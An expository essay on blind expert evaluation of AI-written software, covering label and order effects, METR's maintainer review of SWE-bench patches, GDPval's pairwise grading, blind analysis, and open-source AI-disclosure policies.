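# Blind expert evaluation of AI-generated software: hiding the source, disclosing it, and ordering the comparisons

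## What a blind evaluation of software is and which errors it is meant to prevent

In a blind evaluation of software, experts judge a piece of software without being told who or what made it. Medical trials similarly hide from patients, and often from their doctors, who received the drug and who received the placebo. Blinding matters for software because AI programs called coding agents now write complete changes to existing projects and submit them for review alongside changes written by people. Comparing the two usually means asking experts, and most experts have an opinion about AI before they read the code.

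### Why experts judge software at all

The easiest way to judge code is to run it. A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. A patch (a set of edits to existing code) that passes every test may still be hard to read or to change a year later, or may not fit the rest of the project. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) states that passing tests does not necessarily reflect maintainability or readability.

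*Needle in the Repo* (2026) tested 23 configurations of AI coding tools on 21 editing tasks and checked the structure of the resulting code as well as its behaviour. The tools solved 36.2% of cases. Some of the failed edits passed all the functional tests and failed only the structural checks. The hardest kind of task was controlling which parts of a program depend on which others, where 2 of 46 attempts succeeded. These tools date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better, but code can work without being well structured, whatever the exact success rate.

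Tests also do not measure how well a patch fits the surrounding project. *Learning to Commit* (2026) looks at whether a patch follows the project's conventions and reuses its internal functions, and notes that agents which fail to reuse them typically produce bloated patches. A sound solution can also fail a test, because programmers often write tests to check one specific change and the solution may take a different approach. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this problem in coding benchmarks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

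Evaluating software involves more than checking that it passes its tests. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 79 Master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for the same security flaw, both of which had passed the relevant tests. Each participant made four such choices and explained each one. They mentioned security in 45% of the 372 explanations, ease of understanding in 36% and maintainability in 20%. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, similarly extend evaluation beyond correct behaviour to quality, design decisions and agreement with what the user intended. They also note that the research has no settled word for the activity, which other studies call verifying, assessing or inspecting.

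Experts can still make mistakes. Developers merged 73.5% of the AI-made changes in *Quality and Security Signals*, and many of those changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags questionable Python code. We can't tell from the merge records whether the developers overlooked the warnings or saw them and thought them harmless.

### One example, and the words for it

Suppose an AI wrote ten patches and human contributors wrote another ten. Ten maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, each read all twenty patches and decide which to merge.

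Each patch is an *artifact*, a piece of software work that somebody can judge; a whole program, a test suite or a design document would also count. Each maintainer is an *evaluator*. The *source* of an artifact is whoever or whatever made it: a person, an AI, or a person using an AI. The last case is common, and it is awkward because, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) observes, AI generation, human prompting and manual editing can be so intertwined that a reviewer can hardly tell them apart. The organisers in the example would have to decide what to do with a patch that an AI drafted and a person then rewrote.

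A *source label* is what the organisers tell the maintainers about a patch's source, and it may be true or false. A *label effect* is a change in a maintainer's decision caused by the label alone, as when a maintainer rejects a patch labelled "written by an AI" but would merge the same patch unlabelled. In a *blind evaluation*, the organisers do not reveal the source.

The maintainers can still form a belief about a patch's source when its label is hidden. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, use the term "perceived authorship" for a reviewer's impression that a change is mainly human or mainly AI work, regardless of who wrote each line. *Source recognition* occurs when an evaluator correctly infers the source from the artifact itself, which can let any prejudice for or against AI back into the evaluation. To check for this, the organisers can run a *guess test*,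 in which they ask the maintainers which source they think each patch had. Since half the patches are AI-made, pure guessing would be right about half the time. If the maintainers typically get 16 of 20 right, they can often recognise the source despite the hidden label.

The ten human patches, judged by the same people under the same procedure, form the *human baseline*. Without it, a 50% acceptance rate for the AI patches would be hard to interpret, because maintainers also reject human work. In the study by METR, they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged.

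The organisers could also ask for *pairwise comparisons*, showing two patches for the same task and asking which is better. Either way, the patches appear in some sequence or position, and if that changes the verdict, there is an *order effect*. One kind is *carryover*, where seeing one patch changes how the evaluator judges the next. For example, a mediocre patch may look good after a terrible one. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, or assigning the orders so that AI and human patches appear equally often in each position.

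### Four ways to get the wrong answer

With invented numbers, the example might have ten maintainers each judge ten human patches and ten AI patches, which gives 100 verdicts per source. With the labels visible, they accept the human patches 60 times and the AI patches 45 times. What does this gap of 15 percentage points mean?

Part of it may be a label effect against the AI. Iannone and colleagues found such an effect in an experiment where participants first chose between two patches without knowing the source. The researchers then told them that a human had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Participants abandoned their choice in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when it carried the AI label and in 12 of 186 (6%) when it carried the human one. AI models had written every patch, so the code cannot explain the difference. Some people change their minds on any second look, and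 the 6% gives an idea of how many. Among the 14 professionals, the rate was 2 switches in 28 under each label, but that is too few switches to rule out a moderate effect.

A survey cannot isolate the effect of a label in this way. Of the 239 practitioners who answered a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human ones. That is their attitude to AI-authored changes in general, and they may set it aside when they read actual code.

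The label can also raise the scores given to AI work. An evaluator who expects machine output to be correct may read it less carefully, and Rahman and colleagues warn of reviewers who approve plausible code for that reason. In the example, this would shrink the gap and hide a real weakness in the AI patches. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If five maintainers mark AI work down and the other five mark it up by the same amount, the average label effect is zero even though the label changed every maintainer's scores.

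A label can also change how people read code without changing their verdict. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners human-written code, with some passages falsely labelled as written by a large language model (the kind of AI that writes code). Participants looked longer at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements gave no sign that they inspected those passages more thoroughly.

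Hiding the source does not prevent order effects, which can also produce a gap between the ratings of human and AI patches. If the organisers show all the human patches first, the maintainers will be tired when they reach the AI patches, and may judge them more harshly or approve them too easily.

The fourth error is to attribute a judgment to the label when it reflects a real difference in quality. This error is easy to make with data from working projects. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), developers merged 57% of AI-made performance improvements and 65% of human ones, although the two groups were similar in code length, complexity and number of functions. Those measures do not show whether the improvements worked or whether the project wanted them, so the developers may have had good reasons for the eight-point difference, rather than a prejudice against AI.

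Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, study the same problem with a different label, the author's seniority. An earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google found that senior engineers faced about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones. Senior engineers may write better code, or reviewers may go easier on them. Field data cannot separate these explanations because the code changes along with the author. The researchers therefore held the code fixed and varied only the author's job title. They estimate that bias could account for roughly a third of the Google difference, but warn that this figure comes from a loose comparison between two quite different outcomes.

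Two defensible ways of counting can even give opposite results in a field comparison. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI-made changes to public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub receive independent review more or less often than human ones. The answer depended on whether the study counted the developer who had set the AI to work as a reviewer or as the author.

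In the example, the organisers could give the same patches, without labels, to ten other maintainers. The organisers need a new group because nobody can judge a patch afresh after judging it once. Suppose this group votes to accept human patches 60 times and AI patches 55 times. The gap falls from 15 points to 5, so the label accounts for about 10 points, provided that the two groups are alike and the second group could not tell which patches were AI-generated. The other 5 points could come from quality, the order in which the patches were shown, or chance.

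### What "blind" can mean

The word on its own does not tell a reader what the organisers hid, or from whom. There are at least three possibilities:

- The evaluator does not know the source. This guards against label effects, and it is the sense in which "blind evaluation" has appeared so far.
- The evaluator does not know what scores others gave. This keeps the judgements independent, so that ten maintainers amount to ten opinions and not one opinion with nine echoes.
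- The analyst does not know the condition. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a written comment counts as a complaint about readability, and a person who knows which patches came from the AI may decide the borderline cases differently.

The label "double-blind" can cover any combination of these. One example is *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a benchmark from a team at the Chinese company Tencent. It has 1,825 tasks in which AI models write small interactive programs, such as web pages and games, and another AI model scores the results. To check whether those scores were reliable, the team had several experienced front-end engineers independently score the programs that six models wrote for 280 of the tasks. The team used the median of the engineers' scores as the human score.

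The team calls this protocol double-blind, meaning that the engineers did not know the automated judge's scores and saw the samples in random order. The listed safeguards do not include concealing which model made each program.

The protocol suits the team's purpose, which was to measure how often the judge and the engineers ranked programs the same way. Six programs for one task form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the agreement rate is the share of pairs that the judge and the engineers put in the same order. The best judge reached 90.95%. Engineers who had seen the judge's scores might have adjusted their rankings to match, which would have inflated that figure. But the protocol as described does not guard against an engineer's preference for a particular company's model. It also cannot show how experts treat AI work relative to human work, because the comparison included no human-made programs.

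### The choices every study has to make

Anyone who runs such an evaluation has to decide which artifacts to show, who judges them, what to tell the evaluators, what form the verdict takes, and in what order to show everything. These choices differed quite a bit among four of the studies above.

| Study | Artifacts | Evaluators | Information about the source | Form of judgement | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
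| Iannone and colleagues | Eight AI-made security patches | 79 students, 14 professionals | None at first, then a false claim that a human wrote one of each pair | Pairwise choice, then a second choice | Sides balanced; security flaws in a fixed order |
| Butler and colleagues | Four code snippets | 447 Microsoft engineers | Random labels for AI use and seniority | Single ratings | Labels assigned at random to snippets |
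| Khojah and colleagues | Four files of human-written code | 32 practitioners | False AI labels on some passages | Eye tracking and interviews | Files and labels rotated through eight orders |
| *ArtifactsBench* | Programs by six AI models for 280 tasks | Several front-end engineers | Not specified | Single scores, converted into pairs | Random |

The choice of artifacts determines which explanations of a result can be ruled out. Khojah and colleagues used code from before October 2021, when today's AI coding tools were not yet in general use, so they could be confident that people had written all of it. Students and professionals behaved differently in the security experiment, which suggests that the choice of evaluators can also change the result.

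Researchers must decide whether to tell evaluators that AI is involved at all, as well as whether to label each item. Participants in that experiment did not know at first that AI was involved. The maintainers in the running example might know that half the patches are AI-made without knowing which half, and that knowledge may lead them to look for signs of AI authorship.

Single ratings and pairwise comparisons measure different things. A comparison picks up small preferences and does not depend on how strict each evaluator is, but it also forces a choice. Iannone and colleagues, for example, allowed only one preference even when a participant thought both patches were adequate. A maintainer who prefers patch A to patch B may want to merge both or neither, and only a separate verdict on each patch shows which.

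### Three views, and where they part

The first view is that organisers should hide the source so that evaluators' opinions about AI don't affect the verdict. The second is that they should disclose it, because knowing that an AI made the code helps a reviewer look for the right faults. In the practitioner writing that Agarwal and colleagues collected, scepticism towards AI code leads to deeper review, while polished code makes reviewers less careful. The third view is that researchers should rely less on opinions and measure what happens when people use the software later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) did this by randomly assigning new developers to extend code that others had written with or without AI assistance.

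Which view is right depends largely on facts. If an AI label does not change experts' verdicts on the same code, hiding it gains little. If experts recognise AI work anyway, hiding the label may not hide the source. If presentation order affects verdicts as much as the label does, both blind and open evaluations need to correct for it. If experts cannot tell which patches are AI-generated and still prefer the human ones, the remaining explanations for that preference have to be worked out.

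## The case for hiding the source, and how it is done

Supporters of blind evaluation believe that a verdict on a patch should depend only on the patch. Their case also requires that people cannot reliably discount what they know. Otherwise, the organisers could show maintainers the source label and ask them to ignore it, which would be easier than hiding it.

### Why an instruction to ignore the label may not work

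A maintainer who knows an AI wrote a patch and finds it wordy can't check whether it would have seemed wordy otherwise. Maintainers who suspect they are biased have to guess how strongly, and may overcorrect. The organisers can't correct the scores afterwards either, because there is no single number to subtract. The label may sway some maintainers and not others, and it probably matters more for a borderline patch than for one that obviously fails.

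One objection to blinding is that the source is evidence about quality. If AI patches to a project have often contained hidden bugs, a sensible maintainer will trust the next one less. Supporters of blinding can accept this and still want a blind study, because the study is meant to find out how good the AI patches are.

Suppose a maintainer believes, before reading any code, that 80% of human patches and 60% of AI patches are sound. The maintainer then reads a patch and notices a feature that is twice as common in sound patches as in unsound ones. If a human wrote the patch, the odds that it is sound rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If an AI wrote it, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 3:1, or 75%. A maintainer who merges only when at least 80% sure will merge the human patch and reject the AI one, even if the code is identical.

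That may be a good way to run a project. In a study, however, the rejection would count as a finding that AI patches are worse, even though the maintainer had assumed this from the start. A maintainer who doesn't know the source must start with the same estimate for both patches, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the code.

### Evidence from medicine

None of this shows how large the problem is in practice. Medicine has far more data on that than software does, though its two main studies disagree.

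Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes called for some judgement, such as how well a patient could function. The researchers compared odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% in favour of the treatment.

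For example, suppose half of the untreated patients do badly, and blinded assessors find that 44% of the treated patients do. The odds ratio is 0.8. An exaggeration of 36% would lower it to about 0.51, as if only 34% of the treated patients had done badly. Results varied a great deal between trials, and in some of them the unblinded assessors rated the treatment less favorably than the blinded ones did.

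Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2020) found no such effect on average in the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question, and compared blinded trials with unblinded ones within each meta-analysis. For the blinding of assessors who judged subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The researchers concluded that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect. They recommended keeping blinding as a safeguard in the meantime.

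The 2012 study is better designed to show that knowing the treatment can change a verdict, because blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, much like giving the same patch to two groups of maintainers. But it covered only 21 trials, and researchers who arrange two sets of assessors may do so because they already expect bias. MetaBLIND drew on many more trials, but it compared trials that differed in more than blinding. For example, an unblinded trial might also have been larger or more careful, which could hide an effect of blinding.

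Neither figure carries over to software. Medical assessors often hope that a new treatment works, so their errors tend to favour it, while reviewers of AI code may be biased for or against it. The medical evidence does support the more modest argument that unblinded experts can make substantial errors, and that an organiser can't tell in advance whether a particular study will have them.

### Running a blind evaluation

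The example with ten AI patches and ten human ones requires more than hiding the labels. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and OpenAI have both run larger blind evaluations, and their choices illustrate most of the steps.

1. Match the artifacts by task. If the AI patches fix harder bugs than the human ones, they may look worse for that reason alone. METR used AI and human patches for the same reported problems, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did the same for professional work in general: OpenAI's graders compared AI and human responses to one request, with the same reference files.

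2. Remove names and stray files. The author's name and email address have to go, and so does any line in which a coding agent credits itself. Agents also leave debugging files behind. METR deleted these because nobody had told the agents to clean up. (For the first few patches it left the files in and told the maintainers to ignore them.) OpenAI took the models' names out of filenames but did not touch style or content. Rewriting the work would hide its source better, but the graders would then be judging the editor as well.

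3. Submit everything through one channel. A patch that arrives by email next to nineteen on the project's website will stand out. METR uploaded its patches to a private copy of each project on GitHub, so that maintainers could review them in the usual way. Each copy was in the state the project had been in when the problem was open. As a result the automatic checks that normally run on every new change did not work, and METR told the maintainers instead that the patches had passed an automated grader.

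4. Mix in human work. Without it there is no human baseline, and a maintainer who knows that the whole pile came from an AI is not blind at all. The proportion matters too. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones, so a maintainer who assumed that every patch was AI-made would have been right 86% of the time, against 50% with ten of each.

5. Decide what to tell the evaluators. Saying nothing about AI keeps them from hunting for signs of it, but some may feel deceived when they find out. METR told its maintainers that some of the patches came from humans. It did not say which ones, or that the projects had already merged them.

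6. Keep the key from the analyst. The key is the list that links each patch to its source, and somebody other than the analyst should hold it.

The steps can conflict. Matching by task is easiest with problems that people have already solved, but a maintainer may remember the human solution. New problems avoid this, but the organisers then have to pay people to solve them.

### What METR's maintainers decided

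METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The patches addressed 95 problems. Three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written the AI patches.

For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes. When requesting changes, the maintainer also gave the main reason, which could be that the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The patches came in waves, and no problem appeared twice in the same wave. METR found no sign that the wave affected the decisions.

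For the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only AI patches that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR counted the others as rejections without review. This would understate the models' performance if the tests failed many good patches, so the maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems.

#### The adjustment

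The projects had already merged all of the human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR treated the rejections as noise in the review process and divided the AI merge rates by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. All of the human patches pass the automated tests, so the same adjustment leaves the automated scores unchanged.

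Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches and no unmergeable ones. If 50 out of 100 AI patches are mergeable, they will accept 34, and dividing by 0.68 recovers the 50. But reviewers who wrongly reject good patches may also wrongly accept bad ones, in which case the adjustment overstates the models' performance. If they accept 10% of the unmergeable patches, for example, 34 acceptances imply only about 41 mergeable patches (0.68 × 41 + 0.10 × 59 ≈ 34). The human patches can't be used to estimate how often maintainers accept bad patches, because none of them was known to be bad.

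#### The results

The AI merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment probably explains why press accounts gave different rejection rates. LeadDev reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests, depending on the model, which fits the raw figures. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported about half, which is also how METR summarises the adjusted result.

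The maintainers did not accept every human patch. Readers can easily miss this because METR's main chart expresses all scores as a percentage of the human baseline, which puts the human patches at 100% by definition, and because all the human patches did pass the automated tests.

The gap seems to reflect more than fussiness about final details. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and the results were very similar when it counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. Some of the rejected patches had failed to solve the problem at all, even though they passed the tests. The kinds of fault also varied between models. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

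The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so a strict project and a strict person would look the same in the data. All three gaps are in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the tests are too lenient, but their average size is less certain with only four people.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact figures, because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

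METR found weaker evidence that the models were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. When METR kept only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

#### What the blind contributed

The 24-point gap is between the maintainers' judgments and the results of automated tests. Prejudice against AI among the maintainers would have widened it. Hiding the source makes prejudice a less likely explanation for the gap, although METR concedes that the maintainers may have guessed the source of some patches.

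Hiding the source does not make the comparison between humans and AI fair, and METR warns against reading it that way. Each model had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback, and the human patches in the study were the final merged versions. In one respect the rules favoured the models, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include tests.

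In an earlier comparison of automated tests with human review, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks without a blind. Comparing the two studies can't establish how much the blind changed the results, because METR altered several other things at the same time. The later study used actual maintainers as reviewers, took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, tested five models, and included human patches as a baseline. Its tasks were also much easier, with the average human solution changing about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the earlier review. To isolate the effect of the blind, METR would have had to show the same patches, with their sources labeled, to a second group of maintainers.

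The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates probably don't hold for current models. METR also expects that better prompting could have fixed many of the quality problems in the models it tested.

### GDPval, where experts compare the work directly

METR's maintainers judged one patch at a time, whereas OpenAI's graders in GDPval compared each AI output with a human's work on the same task. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the blind grading covered a subset of 220. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces a deliverable such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file.

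The graders were other experts in the same occupation. They read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times and gave each attempt to three graders, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take roughly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, unless the graders saved time by ranking several deliverables at once.

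This expense is an argument against blind expert evaluation, or at least against doing it often. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI grader as a cheaper alternative, but they still recommend human experts.

The best model in the 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its deliverables as good as or better than the human ones in 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50% would still leave the human work slightly ahead. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and several generations of models have followed.

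The graders' explanations show what they rewarded. Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as page formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Across models, the most common reason for preferring the human version was that the AI had not fully followed the instructions. Hiding the source does not stop a grader from giving too much weight to attractive slides.

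Each score also reflects the prompt and tools the model was given. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its deliverables carefully, including their appearance, its win rate rose by 5 points. They also ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to get its file-creation features, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

GDPval contains little evidence about software. Software developers are one of its 44 occupations, and the graded subset has five tasks per occupation, so about 5 of the 220 tasks are theirs. Each model's result on those tasks depends on 45 comparisons, which are not independent because there are nine per task. A model could go from losing most of the software tasks to winning most of them, and its overall score would barely change. For software, GDPval is more useful as an example of how to run pairwise comparisons than for its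 win rates.

### When the evaluators may know the source

In late 2026, METR staff scored a different kind of AI work: designs for new AI evaluations that METR could use. Producing these designs was one of the tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research.

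Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that none was good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, and METR placed it "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

Neither Faisal nor Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions blinding, or any human designs scored alongside the AI ones. If all the designs came from AI models, the staff would have known the source without a label. It is safest to treat the scores as unblinded.

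If METR's staff are somewhat harsh on AI designs, they might reject a design they would have used if it had come from a colleague, and the finding that none was usable would be too pessimistic. The improvement over the year is less affected, because a constant prejudice would lower both years' scores and largely cancel out of the comparison.

METR could run a blind version by mixing in evaluations designed by people, but staff at a small organisation may recognise a colleague's idea, much as maintainers may recognise a patch their project once merged. Designs from outside researchers would work better.

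### Hiding the source from the analyst

The analyst's choices can affect a result even when the evaluators are blind. METR, for example, excluded the roughly 2% of AI patches whose files were corrupted, counted patches that failed the tests as rejections, and set an 80% threshold for its alternative measure of success. These choices look reasonable, and METR checked some of them by repeating the analysis another way. But an analyst who can see which choice produces the more striking result may prefer it for that reason, without intending to cheat.

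In a blind analysis, the analyst works with codes such as X and Y in place of "human" and "AI". The analyst decides which verdicts to exclude, how to classify unclear comments and which statistics to calculate, and writes these decisions down before the key-holder reveals which code is which. If the analyst could guess the sources from the acceptance rates alone, the key-holder can shuffle the codes between patches while the analyst writes the calculations, then restore the correct codes at the end.

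The need for this depends on how much the analyst has to interpret. A maintainer's choice between accepting a patch and requesting changes requires little interpretation, but free-text comments and ratings of how serious a fault is require much more.

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared two prompts for having an AI model review code, a detailed protocol and a one-sentence request. The model reviewed five files under each prompt, and each fault it reported received a severity grade of S (most severe), A or B. The reviews under the one-sentence prompt contained six S grades, and those under the protocol contained three. Kwon first took this to mean that the short prompt led the model to exaggerate.

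A single grader, who knew which prompt had produced each finding, had assigned the original grades. Kwon therefore pooled the findings, removed duplicates, shuffled them, and deleted the old grades and any mention of the prompt. Five new graders, each taking one file, then assessed about 75 findings and gave no S grades. The nine original S grades covered seven different faults, because two of the faults were reported under both prompts. Three of the seven became A, three became B, and the last turned out to be a false claim about the code.

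These graders were all AI models from the same family as the model that had written the reviews, so Kwon repeated the exercise with Gemini and GPT-5.5, which also gave no S grades. One human looked at only the seven disputed faults. That person at first kept the top grade for one of them, a claim that outside code could alter a table of permissions, but withdrew that grade after checking the source code. The same person had drawn up the study's list of known faults, so this check was not independent.

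The study does not show that knowledge of the prompt had inflated all seven grades, because the new graders were also given a fixed rubric. It reserved S for faults that block normal operation and either let an attacker in or fail in an unsafe way, whereas the original short prompt had asked for grades without defining them. The stricter definition alone could have removed the S grades. To separate the effects of blinding and the rubric, Kwon would have needed another group of graders who used the same rubric but could see which prompt had produced each finding. The study also provides no evidence about the effect of labels on AI work, because every review came from an AI and only the review method and the earlier grade were hidden.

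It does show how a conclusion can depend on a single round of grading. Kwon withdrew the claim about exaggeration, and a second result weakened. In the original run, the detailed protocol had fully identified two of eight known faults and the short prompt none. Kwon then ran both prompts three more times in separate sessions and had an AI grader from another model family score the reviews without being told which prompt had produced each one. The protocol found 6 of a possible 24 and the short prompt 5. Part of this change came from the reviews themselves, because with the short prompt the model now reported faults that it had missed or described differently the first time.

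## The case for telling evaluators that an AI made the artifact

Supporters of disclosure object that blind studies don't reflect how software is reviewed in practice. A maintainer who receives a patch can normally see who sent it, ask what a strange line is for, and decide how much checking the work needs. If maintainers know that an AI wrote a patch and review it differently for that reason, acceptance rates from a blind study may be a poor guide to what would happen in a real project.

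### How knowing the source could help

The argument assumes that AI code fails differently from human code. Määttä and colleagues cite earlier research that found hidden bugs in AI code, or bugs unlike the ones people write. Agarwal and colleagues describe another problem they call code opacity. No person formed the intention behind the code, so the reviewer cannot ask anyone about it and must work it out from the code.

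In an invented example, a maintainer has time for one thorough check per patch, either for code that duplicates something the project already has or for forgotten special cases such as an empty list. Of ten AI patches, four duplicate existing code and one forgets a special case. Among ten human patches, those counts are reversed. A maintainer who knows the source can check AI patches for duplication and human patches for special cases, and will find 8 of the 10 faults. A maintainer who doesn't know it, and always checks for duplication, will find 5. The blind result is also unfair to the AI, because the maintainer finds four faulty AI patches and only one faulty human patch, although each source had five.

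Linux kernel developers have used similar reasoning. Early in 2026 the project began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches made with AI help. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed in July to stop naming the model in the tag, and argued that the shorter version would still give reviewers a "careful review" signal. Koolstra (2026) replied that reviewers needed to know what the contributor had used the AI for. A patch with AI-written tests may need different checks from one with an AI-written fix.

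The policy of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, welcomes AI contributions and asks for disclosure "so reviewers know what to look for".

### What practitioners report

The 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues contains the most detailed account of how reviewers think they respond to AI code. The researchers collected 38,709 public Reddit threads, engineering blogs and other web articles. They removed those that were not really about code review and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model then attached short descriptive codes to passages in the sample, each with a verbatim quotation. It did this from three viewpoints: neutral, looking for ways AI might harm review, and looking for ways it might improve review. The researchers used these codes to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

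According to the theory, polished code makes reviewers less careful. AI code often looks clean and conventional, and practitioners describe colleagues who approve it quickly because it looks professional. A reviewer who distrusts AI code reads it more closely, which takes longer but catches more faults. One practitioner treats AI code like the work of a very confident but only moderately competent junior developer. The theory also holds that scepticism can offset the effect of polish, and that reviewers become more sceptical when they see an AI produce different output from one run to the next.

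These are reported beliefs. The researchers did not watch anyone review code or count the bugs that sceptical reviewers caught, and reviewers who believe that suspicion helps rarely know which bugs they missed. Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed, not validated. They warn that online writing over-represents vocal early adopters and companies with products to sell, and that AI may have written some of the documents.

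The theory supports disclosure only if an AI label makes reviewers sceptical, and it may not. In a separate analysis of GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that over 50% of the agent-made changes that developers merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for human changes. The researchers could identify these changes as agent-made, so the projects probably could too, yet many projects merged them without human review.

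Better evidence may come from Määttä and colleagues, who surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland between December 2025 and February 2026. Fifty-one of them answered a question about whether they check AI-generated code differently from human-written code. The researchers plan to analyse those answers together with 20 to 50 interviews, though both rely on what reviewers say they do.

### How often reviewers know the source

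The realism argument also depends on reviewers knowing the source in practice. For 40.1% of the agent-made changes that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, and so must have known the source.

When the contributor and the reviewer are different people, the reviewer depends on disclosure. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is compulsory under 48.8% of the policies and explicitly optional under 4.6%, while the rest give no guidance. The details vary a lot:

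- Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the description of their change. It doesn't penalise AI use, but it rejects changes that it suspects of containing undisclosed AI work.
- The Python project appreciates disclosure but doesn't require it.
- Requests, a popular Python library, makes contributors remove any line that credits an AI as co-author and take ownership of all the code.
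- The programming language Zig bans AI-generated code and prose altogether.

Contributors may not follow a disclosure rule. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only about 10% of 18,533 changes to a recent version of the kernel carried the Assisted-by tag, although developers believe AI use is much more common. Some contributors had not heard of the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Maintainers can't do much about this because, as a developer pointed out in the July mailing-list discussion, a contributor can deny having used AI. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

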